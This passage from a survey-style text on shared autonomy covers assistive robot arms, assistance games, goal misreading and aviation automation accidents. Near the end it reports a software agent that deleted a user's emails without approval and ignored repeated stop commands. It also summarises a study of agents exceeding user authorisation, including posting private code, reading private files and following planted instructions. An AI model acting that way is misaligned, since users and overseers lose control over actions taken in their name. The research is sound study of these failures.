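Nikolaidis and colleagues describe warning users of the adaptive robot and the follower that the robot had "a mind of its own", but mention no such warning for the inflexible robot. Some of the difference in trust between the inflexible robot and the others may therefore come from the warning. The participants also could not see why the other bottle was better, so the result shows that many people will go along with a robot but doesn't show that they understood its reasons.

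### Changing places

Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs, so that each member learns what the other needs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, tried this with 36 people and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person's job was to place three screws, and Abbie's was to drill them. They practised in a virtual workshop:

1. The person placed screws and Abbie drilled, while the software counted what the person did in each situation.
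2. They swapped. The person drilled, and Abbie placed screws the way its software predicted that the person would. The software gave extra weight to each drilling action the person chose.
3. The software computed a new plan for Abbie, and the pair began another round.

A comparison group placed screws in every round and rated each of Abbie's actions as good, neutral or bad. In both groups, Abbie started with a plan that clearly differed from what the person wanted.

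After the training, each person described what Abbie should do at every stage. Abbie's plan matched 96 percent of these choices in the cross-training group and 75 percent in the other group. Each person then did the task with a real robot. Among the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one, those who had cross-trained waited 7.2 seconds on average and the others 10.2. Cross-trained people and the robot also moved at the same time for longer. On a five-point scale, cross-trained people rated their trust in Abbie to do the right thing at the right time at 3.84, compared with 2.82 in the other group.

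Swapping roles gives the robot demonstrations of its own job and shows the person what the robot expects of them. The experiment can't separate these effects because the comparison group gave only ratings, which contain much less information than demonstrations. A group that demonstrated the drilling without ever seeing Abbie place screws might have done just as well.

When users steer an assistive arm without help in the first few sessions, they are already demonstrating the task to the machine, which is half of a role swap. In the other half, the machine would act out what it has learned on a screen, so that the user could spot a wrong habit before it affected a real cup.

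### When a machine may steer a person

In cross-training, the robot mainly learns the person's way of working, while the bounded-memory model moves the person towards the robot's way. Moving the person is easiest to defend when they care about the result and not the method, and the robot has better information about the method. For example, someone who wants a table out of the room probably doesn't mind which way HERB faces, and HERB's designers know where its sensor points.

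The bottles are a harder case because a user may want the left bottle first for a reason the scores of 11 and 10 leave out, such as a leak. The model treats the user's resistance only as a sign of low adaptability, so although it may eventually give way, its scores still won't account for the leak.

In another table-carrying experiment with 43 people, those who trusted the robot more at the start and had less confidence in themselves were more likely to adopt its strategy, though people who doubt themselves are not necessarily wrong. A disabled user who depends on a robotic arm every day may give in because resisting it is tiring, and the machine would then record them as adaptable.

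Often the machine could tell the person what to do. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Nikolaidis and others had the robot speak during the table task. Telling people which way to turn the table was the most effective approach and kept their trust. Explaining the reason worked less well because many participants doubted the robot's statements.

The robot can also show the person what it can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how people's expectations of a robot's abilities change. The robot chooses between revealing an ability and taking the best action given what the person already knows. Teams did better with this robot than with robots that planned as if people would adapt completely.

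A machine should therefore steer a person only in their choice of method, tell them it is doing so, and let them refuse easily. It should also treat a refusal as possible evidence about what the person values.

### Assistance games

Treating refusals as evidence comes naturally in an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Person and machine act in the same world, and the same objective scores them both, but only the person knows what it is. In symbols, both receive

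*R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*)

where *s*, *h* and *a* are the state, the human input and the machine action, as before. The person's preferences, *θ*, are known to the person and hidden from the machine, which starts with only a probability for each possible *θ*. The machine has no strategy of its own to push. It does well only if the person does, so finding out what they want is worth some effort, and the person gains by teaching it.

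An example from the paper shows the benefit of teaching. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips very slightly more:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
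|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A person working alone would make two paperclips, but a robot that saw this would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 from the robot's better choice. When both use their best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

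The noisily rational model assumes that people act as if the machine weren't learning from them. When it is learning, a person does better by choosing actions for what they reveal about their intent, much as a robot does with legible motion. The longer the machine will use what it learns, the more reason the person has to accept slightly worse performance now to teach it. A new user of a robot arm might reasonably spend the first morning guiding it the long way around the laptop so that it learns to keep clear.

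This ideal is attractive but requires a lot from both partners. The person has to know how the robot will interpret a demonstration, and the robot has to account for that knowledge. The robot's starting probabilities also have to include the person's actual preferences. The calculation grows so quickly that for years researchers solved only small examples.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and others made this approach practical for a much larger problem. Their assistant helps someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told what the structure is. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to list. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and how much each possible move would help, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. In a user study, participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with the assistant than without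 it.

This result counters the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve, at least for one complex task. But in Minecraft the assistant only had to work out which building the person wanted, so the study is more relevant to inferring a goal during a task than to learning about a person over many tasks. The assistant also trained with a simulated builder, so its help depends on real people behaving enough like the simulation.

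### Whether time builds understanding

Familiarity seems to help people who work together by touch. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* reports that human pairs who had got used to each other performed better together. But Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent no better after longer service together. Pairs joined by touch can feel every mistake immediately, while an officer may not find out for months that a superior meant something else.

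People can come to trust a robot more without understanding it any better. In the table-carrying experiment, 43 people each did four trials, and the robot reset its estimate of their adaptability halfway through. People who had insisted on their own strategy in the first half trusted the robot more afterwards. Only 13 percent of them switched to the robot's strategy in the second half, although the researchers had expected the increased trust to make them more willing to follow it.

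These people had learned that the robot would give way. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79 percent also did so in the hallway. One explained that HERB would work it out eventually, "so I stood my ground". These participants were right about how the robot would behave, but that didn't help them understand why it had tried to turn the table the other way.

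A machine that keeps learning can also make a user's accurate model of it out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and others studied people who took advice from a program. An update that made the program more accurate overall could make the team perform worse if it introduced mistakes in cases where people had learned to rely on the program. SARI retrains between sessions, so its user faces a small update every time.

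Sometimes both partners correct the same error. Suppose the gripper keeps stopping 4 centimetres too far left. The user starts aiming 4 centimetres further right, and overnight the machine learns to do the same. Next day the gripper stops 4 centimetres too far right. If the person corrects a fraction *p* of the error after each session and the machine corrects a fraction *m*, then

next error = (1 − *p* − *m*) × last error

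When a person and an assistant each correct the whole mismatch between them after every session, they overshoot, so the mismatch reverses direction each time and never shrinks. If the person corrects half of it and the assistant a fifth, 30 percent remains after one session and 9 percent after two.

Something similar happened in a pilot of the table-carrying task with 30 people. The robot's model used only one step of history, and in 23 percent of cases the person and robot kept switching strategies without settling on the same one, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When a person went back to their original strategy, the robot's model treated this as adaptation. With three steps of history, the robot could detect that the person was insisting on that strategy. Having the machine learn more slowly and notify the person when it has changed something should help for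 the same reason.

Few studies are large or long enough to show how these effects balance out. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant an informal evaluation or none. The rest had a median of ten participants, which is still too few. If half of the ten adapt to the robot and half don't, researchers can only compare trust between two groups of five. The experiments described here were also short, with people attempting a task three, four or nine times.

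In one of the few studies that lasted for weeks, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and others followed 20 drivers for a month. Ten of them had a car that helped to steer as well as controlling its speed. When using that system, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, by the end of the month as at the beginning. They may have understood the system better by then, but it still needed an attentive driver.

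For assistive robots, the closest equivalent is *Independence in the Home* (2024), by Akhil Padmanabha and others, in which a man with quadriplegia used a head-worn sensor to control a mobile robot in his own home for seven days and also tried a form of shared control. The study was mainly about the sensor, not about a machine that learned his habits. A study of mutual learning would need a machine that keeps retraining, several users, and a regular test in which each user predicts what the arm will do next. Comparing those predictions with the users' trust ratings each week would show whether their trust or their ability to predict the arm was growing faster.

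## When the machine misreads the person's objective

Even a user who has learned to predict the arm will sometimes find it heading for the wrong object. In a *misreading*, the automated partner acts on a wrong estimate of what the person wants. Misreadings have at least five causes, and the user's natural response of pushing harder in the right direction works for only some of these.

| Cause | Example with the arm | Does more steering help? |
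|---|---|---|
| The machine picks the wrong goal from its goal set | The user wants the tissue, and the arm heads for the cup | Usually. Each push towards the tissue counts against the cup |
| The true goal is missing from the goal set | The user wants a pen, and the set contains only the tissue and the cup | No. The belief moves to the listed goal that fits least badly |
| The machine pursues the right goal against an unstated constraint | The arm brings a full cup over the laptop | Only if the machine's model includes the laptop |
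| The intent has changed | The user wanted the tissue, then decides to have tea | Slowly, because the earlier pushes still count |
| The machine has lost an instruction | The user said to ask before lifting anything hot, and a restart wiped the instruction | No. Steering doesn't repeat the instruction |

### The wrong goal from the goal set

Lane-keeping assistance must determine whether the driver intends to stay in the lane or leave it. Suppose a driver comes round a bend, finds a cyclist ahead and swerves without signalling. The sensors detect a car crossing the line with no signal, as they would if a tired driver drifted. The motor therefore turns the steering wheel back towards the middle of the lane, where the cyclist is.

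A system that resists every unsignalled lane crossing may be following a good rule, even though it sometimes misreads the driver's intent. If 95 of every 100 such crossings are drifts, the system is right 95 times. But many of the other five will be emergencies, in which the driver has no time to signal and resistance is most dangerous. The driver can overpower the motor, but may first have to work out whether the tug on the wheel comes from the assistance, a rut in the road or a burst tyre.

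### The missing pen

Now suppose the user of the arm wants a pen, which isn't in the goal set. The pen lies beyond the tissue, so the user's pushes look more like a clumsy reach for the tissue than a reach for the cup. Someone who wants the pen would make each push with probability 0.9, someone who wants the tissue with probability 0.3, and someone who wants the cup with probability 0.1. The machine never uses the 0.9, because it doesn't consider the pen. It starts with even odds between the tissue and the cup, and each push triples the odds in favor of the tissue. After three pushes the odds are 27 to 1, and the machine assigns the tissue a probability of 96 percent.

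| Pushes | Belief in "tissue", pen missing | Chance that someone who wants the tissue would push this way every time | Belief in "tissue", pen included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The second column rises while the third falls. Making the probabilities add up to one keeps the ratio between the tissue and the cup but discards how badly both fit. The 96 percent is the probability that the user wants the tissue, assuming they want either the tissue or the cup, and that assumption is false.

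More data can't correct this error. Each further push of the usual kind triples the odds of the tissue over the cup, so the machine becomes more confident. The pen's probability stays at zero because it started at zero and each update only multiplies it. Stray pushes hardly change the result. Suppose the joystick allows only two pushes, and the user makes nine of the usual kind and one of the other. The stray push has a probability of 0.7 under "tissue" and 0.9 under "cup", so it slightly favours the cup, but the final odds are still over 15,000 to 1 for the tissue.

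Every rule that ties the machine's help to its belief then goes wrong. An arm that asks "Tissue or cup?" while the more likely goal has a probability below 80 percent stops asking after the second push. If the machine's share of control equals the gap between the two probabilities, that share reaches 0.93 after the third push. The entropy measure gives the machine a smaller share, but it is still 0.78.

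Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, produced this effect with a simulated seven-jointed arm. They gave the arm's software two known goals, then moved the arm along the best path to a third goal that the software lacked. The software's belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A rule based on belief would then have cut the user's share of control to zero. A rule based on distance also failed, because the path passed close to a known goal, where the machine took over and the person had to steer against it. Zurek and colleagues note an exception when the user happens to move in a way that fits all the known goals equally badly, in which case the belief stays spread out.

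Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* that most shared-autonomy methods still rely on a fixed list of goals. In their system, a language model keeps rewriting the list during the task, using a description of the scene and a record of the goals the user has completed or rejected. Once the oven is open, for example, the model can add "put food in the oven". In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering with this system than with other recent methods, and were more satisfied. Updating the list makes it less likely that the user's goal will be missing, but a model that lists writing as the obvious use of a pen may still omit wedging a window open with it.

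### The right goal in the wrong way

A machine can also have the right goal but lack the person's preference about how to reach it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to keep cups close to the table as it carries them. The person pushes the robot's arm down, but the software can't represent any preference about distance from the table. A method that has to explain the push anyway will attribute it to something else, such as a preference for staying further from a person's face.

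This is the same problem as in the pen example, except that the machine's hypotheses leave out the person's preference instead of their goal. Bobu and colleagues observe that even methods that track their uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. A missing preference is harder to notice than a missing goal because the cup still arrives, so an experiment that counts successful deliveries would not record the misreading.

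Adding preferences to the model makes such gaps rarer but harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more a model can express, the more easily some wrong hypothesis will explain the person's input fairly well. The machine then treats whatever that hypothesis doesn't explain as clumsiness. Only a larger and more varied set of inputs would show that no single hypothesis explains them all.

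### When the person changes their mind

Many systems, including the one in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), treat the goal as fixed for the whole task. A user who changes their mind can still redirect the system, but slowly, because their new input has to outweigh all their earlier input.

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) reports simulations in which users headed for one coffee cup and switched to another partway through. The longer they had headed for the first cup, the harder it was to get away from it, until they could not do so at all. The system's learned mapping from inputs to arm movements depended on its belief about which cup the user wanted. While that belief was spread across the cups, an input chose between them. Once the belief was concentrated on one cup, the same input only adjusted how the arm approached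 that cup, and no input could redirect the arm to the other.

Simulated users could switch goals once a change in the training method kept the necessary inputs available. These users steered almost perfectly after changing their minds, so clumsy steering did not cause the original failure. They had lost the means to correct the machine because it had been right about their goal at first.

### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

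On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed while landing at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the *go lever*, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The lever sits under the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot's fingers move toward it when they grip the knob.

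The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go lever at about 1,070 feet | The flight guidance switches to go-around mode and thrust rises |
| 7 | The captain tells him to "disengage it" | The mode stays the same |
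| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots while the first officer pushes the nose down | The autopilots also go into go-around mode and start trimming the nose up |
| 15 to 34 | A pilot presses the trim switch three times | The switch does nothing while the autopilots are on. The trim gets close to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | The first officer switches the autopilots off | The trim stays where it is |
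| 52 | The first officer has just reported that he still can't push the nose down | A protection against stalling adds full thrust, which pitches the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the control wheel fully forward | The aircraft starts to climb |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | The climb steepens until the nose points 53 degrees up |
| 100 | | The aircraft, which has stalled, hits the ground |

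The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilots trimmed the aircraft by moving the whole tailplane, which has about three times the area of the elevators. At first the two effects roughly cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, so its path gave little sign of the conflict. But the tailplane kept moving, and eventually pushing the wheel could no longer counteract it.

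The pilot and the automation misread each other. The automation treated an accidental input as a decision to go around. The pilot then pushed the nose down for half a minute, which is a strange thing to do during a climb, but the automation's logic didn't connect that push with a wish to land. It treated the push like any other disturbance and trimmed against it to return to the climb.

The crew also misread the automation, though less obviously. The captain knew it was in go-around mode and reminded the first officer twice. But pressing the landing mode button did not cancel a go-around unless the crew had first selected other modes for both the horizontal and the vertical path. The investigators think the crew probably just pressed the button. The captain also kept telling the first officer to push. The investigators suggest that he may not have known the autopilots were on, may have believed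 the first officer had left go-around mode, or may have expected to be able to overpower the autopilot because of his experience on the Boeing 747. Nine seconds after the first officer switched the autopilots off, the captain was still asking about "that land mode".

In the symbols used earlier, *g* was landing, *ĝ* was a go-around, and the captain knew *ĝ*. Knowing the wrong estimate should have made the mistake less harmful, because the captain could steer away from it. Here, steering away drove the trim to its limit. The person therefore needs to know both what the machine is aiming for and what it will do when they resist.

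Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* presents the crash as a conflict of goals between the automation and the crew. That describes the forces on the tail, but nobody on board wanted a go-around until the last 34 seconds. The autopilots only followed a selected mode and did not estimate what the pilots wanted. But the mode stood in for the pilots' goal, and the automation acted on it even though it was wrong. The accident therefore belongs with cases where the machine chooses the wrong goal from a set that also contains the right one.

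The crash had other causes besides the misreading. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists twelve factors, including an unclear manual, the lack of a direct warning about the trim, poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over. The autopilots had also been off for 56 seconds when the aircraft hit the ground, so they were no longer working toward the wrong goal, but for most of that time the tailplane stayed near where they had left it.

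### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* means acting as though the automation were in a different mode, or as though its mode did something else. The Nagoya captain's mistake may have been of either kind. Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994), in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, trace pilots' difficulties in following the automation to four things:

- Its complexity, including its many modes.
- Its ability to change modes without a command from the pilot.
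- Poor feedback from the displays.
- The lack of any explicit representation of what the pilots currently intend.

Better displays alone could not have fixed all of these problems, because the last one concerns the machine's understanding of the person, while the others concern the person's understanding of the machine.

Javaux and colleagues also explain why a mode can surprise someone who knows its name. They distinguish three kinds of automated resource. A *function* has one effect, like the switch for the seat-belt sign. A *functional pattern* runs through a fixed sequence, as when the landing gear comes down. An *agent* keeps adjusting what it does to conditions, as a flight management system does. They think some cockpit problems arise because designers gave agents the kind of controls that suit functions. The go lever is a good example, because a pilot triggers it with one movement,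 like a switch, but when the autopilots are on, it starts an agent that responds to everything the pilot does next.

### Failures that are not misreadings

One way to tell a misreading from other failures is to ask whether correcting only the machine's estimate of the objective would have changed the outcome. If the autopilots at Nagoya had been in landing mode, they would have trimmed for the descent, and the pilots would not have had to work against them. In other well-known accidents, the correction would have made no difference.

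Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, and two of the 70 people on board died. According to the accident report, put online by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The engines' reverse thrust would work only when the aircraft's weight had compressed both landing gears. The spoilers, wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, would deploy only when both gears were compressed or wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The crew could not override these conditions. The aircraft reached the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

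The crew had already moved the reverse levers to full, so their intent was clear. The software interpreted that intent correctly but misread the aircraft's state, because its test for being on the ground did not allow for a landing on one leg of the landing gear. The sensors accurately showed that the left gear was uncompressed. The report suggests that a bounce on the right gear gave the crew the false impression that both had touched. It also faults them for not abandoning the landing, as they had come in fast with a tailwind.

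In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the fault began with a sensor. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that relying on a single sensor made the design vulnerable to a false reading. DW reported that maintenance staff had calibrated the Lion Air sensors improperly. In the second crash, near Addis Ababa in March 2019, the nose went down four times without a command from the crew, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* attributes the loss of control to a false reading from one sensor.

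MCAS did not represent or estimate the pilots' goals, so it could not misread them. Even a perfect estimate of their intent would not have been enough to determine whether the software should give way. Pilots who keep pulling the nose up are making their wishes plain, but a pilot who is about to stall may also pull up, and that is when such software is supposed to push the nose down. To distinguish these cases, the software would have needed the true angle of the wing.

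Automation can also get both the intent and the state right and still cause trouble. Javaux and colleagues discuss the China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. After one engine lost power, the autopilot held the left wing down to compensate, much as the crew would have wished. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. American investigators mainly blamed the captain for not monitoring the instruments. Javaux and colleagues put more weight on the design, which gave the crew too little sign of how much the autopilot was compensating. A better reading of the pilots' intent would not have prevented this failure of communication.

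### Software agents that go too far

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source software agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, but in her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages without approval.

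Yue blames the size of the real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue says her instruction disappeared during this process, called *compaction*. Her explanation doesn't settle whether a leftover instruction to be proactive also contributed. She had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find, but according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one.

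If Yue is right, the agent misread the user's objective because it lost an instruction. The user had stated the constraint, and the agent had followed it before. The agent then lost this part of their common ground, but the user kept relying on it. The weeks with the test inbox could not have warned her, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

The agent then failed in a different way. The programmer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on. She finally had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Her instruction to stop was unambiguous, so the agent either did not process the messages or did not obey them, and a better estimate of what Yue wanted from her inbox would not have helped.

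*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not permitted. Four models did every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three *harnesses* (the software that lets a model use tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

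The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate for individual combinations of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. In one task, the user asked for help with a compilation error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. Another agent had to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

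Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They based every task on a case in which an agent had overstepped, and each task includes some pressure to do so again, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on their list, so they may have missed other kinds of overstepping.

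The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate:

| Comparison | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from overstepping | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Malicious instructions planted in the task: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Asked the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

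The differences for effort and for harm were not statistically significant, but the other two were. Agents overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs they completed, so finishing the task didn't mean an agent had behaved well. The association in the last row held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the effort and the subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to notice.

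Not all of this overstepping is misreading. The study recorded what agents did, not what they had inferred about the user. The agent that posted the code may have wrongly inferred that permission to consult a forum included permission to post, in which case it pursued the right goal but violated an unstated constraint. Or it may have understood the limit and crossed it anyway, which would be disobedience. An agent that follows planted instructions makes a third kind of error because it mistakes a stranger's intent for the user's. These problems call for different remedies. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask each agent beforehand what it was allowed to do and compare the answer with its actions.

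### What misreadings cost

The most immediate problem is that the user has to push against the assistance, which takes more work than having no assistance at all. Pushing back also makes the user's input less reliable evidence of what they want. If the user wants the pen but the machine moves the arm towards the tissue, the user may push the arm away from the tissue and towards the cup. The machine then treats that movement as evidence that the user wants the cup.

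Misreadings also reduce trust, even when nothing else goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent only for suggestions and finds that it has already deleted some emails, which were advertisements she would have deleted anyway. They argue that she has still lost some control over what happens in her name, and with it a reason to delegate. They did not test this argument with people, since a program played the user in all their runs. But it fits the loss of trust among the people who saw HERB guess wrong, who had to discount all its guesses because they could not tell the good ones from the bad.

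A person who loses enough trust in the machine switches it off. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this *disuse*, the neglect of automation that would have helped. A driver who turns off lane-keeping assistance after it resists a swerve will not have its help if they later fall asleep at the wheel. Someone who stops using an assistive arm may have to wait for a carer to pass them a tissue.

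Workarounds fall between use and disuse. Javaux and colleagues cite research by René Amalberti on pilots who develop unofficial ways to override or "hijack" the automation so that it serves their official goals. The user of the arm might learn to steer toward the tissue, let the machine carry the gripper most of the way, and wrench it across to the pen at the end. The user gets the pen, but if the machine learns from each session, it may record this one as another case of a person wanting a tissue.

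## Noticing and correcting a misreading

The user's first few pushes towards the pen were a clue that the right goal was missing from the machine's set. To use that clue, the machine needs a second check alongside its usual update.

### Checking whether any goal fits

When the user's goal is in the set, most pushes should have a high probability under that goal. If each has a probability of about 0.8, three in a row have a probability of 0.8³, or 51 percent. Three pushes towards the pen have a probability of only 2.7 percent under "tissue", the better of the two listed goals. A test of absolute fit raises an alarm when this probability is too low, even if the odds strongly favour the tissue over the cup.

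The designer has to decide what counts as too low. People who do want the tissue make this kind of push 30 percent of the time, so 2.7 percent of their reaches will start with three in a row by chance. Someone who reaches for the tissue forty times a day would get about one false alarm a day. Waiting for five in a row reduces that to about one every ten days, but the arm then takes longer to stop pulling towards the tissue when the user wants the pen.

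Another option is to add "something else" to the goal set and treat every push as equally likely under it. If the joystick allows only two kinds of push, each has a probability of 0.5 under "something else". Suppose "something else" starts with a probability of 10 percent, and the tissue and the cup share the rest equally. Its probability rises to 50 percent after three pushes towards the pen and to 74 percent after five. The arm can then stop heading for the tissue, even though "something else" gives it no object to fetch.

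### Corrections that no known preference explains

Bobu and colleagues developed a test of this kind for preferences. Most systems use a fixed value for *β*, the number that describes how consistently a person picks good inputs, but theirs estimates it separately for each objective the robot can represent and treats it as a measure of confidence. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every objective, every *β* is low, and the true objective is probably one the robot can't represent.

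For a physical correction, the software compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

*β* = *k* ÷ [2*λ* × (actual push² − gentlest push²)]

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and *λ* is the weight the model gives to people's dislike of effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5 and lowers the cup by an amount that needed only 3. The squares of these two strengths differ by 16. With a push of 3.2, the difference would have been 1.24 and *β* about 13 times higher. A hard push that barely lowers the cup was probably meant to do something else, such as level it.

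The robot then learns from each correction roughly in proportion to the probability that it can explain the correction. In the earlier example, a push that moved the cup away from the laptop raised the laptop's weight by 1. If the probability were 10 percent, the same push would raise it by about 0.1.

Twelve people tried this check on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the software could not represent what they had to correct. There, the robot with the check ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned fully from every push, and people noticed less unwanted learning. When the software could represent the correction, the two robots did about equally well, so the check seems to do little harm. But people did not feel significantly better understood with it, which may be because the check stops the robot from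 learning the wrong preference without teaching it the right one.

In a separate test, 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that was not among the software's possible objectives. From one starting position, the software correctly had low confidence in every objective. From another, some of their routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the software confidently inferred that they wanted to protect the laptop.

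The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The model predicted that they would lower it immediately, but most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could look unclear even when the software already included the preference being shown. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave.

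### Giving control back

Zurek and colleagues use the same idea to decide how much the machine should help. For each known goal, their software measures how much of a detour the person has made if they are heading there, much as Ramírez and Geffner's planner does. The smaller the detour per time step, the higher the confidence *β*. The person's share of control is 1/*β*, up to a maximum of 1. A confidence of 4 gives the person a quarter of the control, and 1 or less gives them all of it. Pushes towards the pen are a detour on the way to either the tissue or the cup, so the arm would just follow the joystick.

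If confidence in every goal is below a threshold, the system prompts the person for demonstrations, infers the objective behind them and adds it to the set of goals. The new objective can be a skill, such as pouring, or a place to reach.

Eleven people tested the system with a simulated arm and a keyboard because the pandemic prevented the use of a real arm. The study compared the system with no assistance and with a form of blending that gave the machine more control near the predicted goal.

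- **With a known goal**, the system did about as well as blending and better than no assistance.
- **With a missing goal or skill**, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending. They did about as well as with no assistance.
- **After five demonstrations of each new task**, they pressed fewer keys than with no assistance. On the pouring task, their movements were also more efficient.

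The measure of efficient movement was misleading on the pouring task. Blending scored well on it, apparently because it pulled people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

Zurek and colleagues warn that in their system, CASA, a very unsteady user reaching for a known goal may seem to be attempting something new. The people who most need an assistive arm could then lose its help most often. A designer could reduce this problem by first measuring each user's steadiness on familiar tasks. CASA can also fail to detect a new task, as it did when Jonnavittula and colleagues compared it with their own system.

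Bobu and colleagues' robot largely disregards input that it can't explain, while Zurek and colleagues' robot follows it. Both responses are reasonable because the robots use the input differently. The first learns lasting preferences from it, and unexplained input is a poor basis for those. The second uses it to choose its current movement, and even unexplained input is the best available guide to where the user wants the arm to go.

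### Newer ways to fill the gap

More recent systems are designed to avoid leaving out the person's goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an arm that uses a camera to find possible goals instead of starting from a list. Such an arm could include the pen as a possible goal as soon as the camera detected it. In the paper's user study, older methods performed badly and frustrated people when their list of goals was wrong or unknown.

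Fu and colleagues, whose language model rewrites the list during the task, compared their system with Casper on tasks that neither system had in advance. Casper took longer on tasks outside its skills because it kept trying to infer the goal but couldn't add a new one. Even a system with broad knowledge therefore needs a way to detect when it can't help.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learning people's preferences identifies features that their demonstrations have probably covered too thinly. It names those features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered people's preferences significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection. The requests also show the user what the robot has yet to learn, such as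 how close to the laptop it may carry a cup.

### Showing pilots the inferred intent

All these checks depend on the machine detecting its own mistake. The alternative is for the machine to show the person its estimate of their intent and let them correct it. The US Army tried this in a helicopter cockpit in the 1990s.

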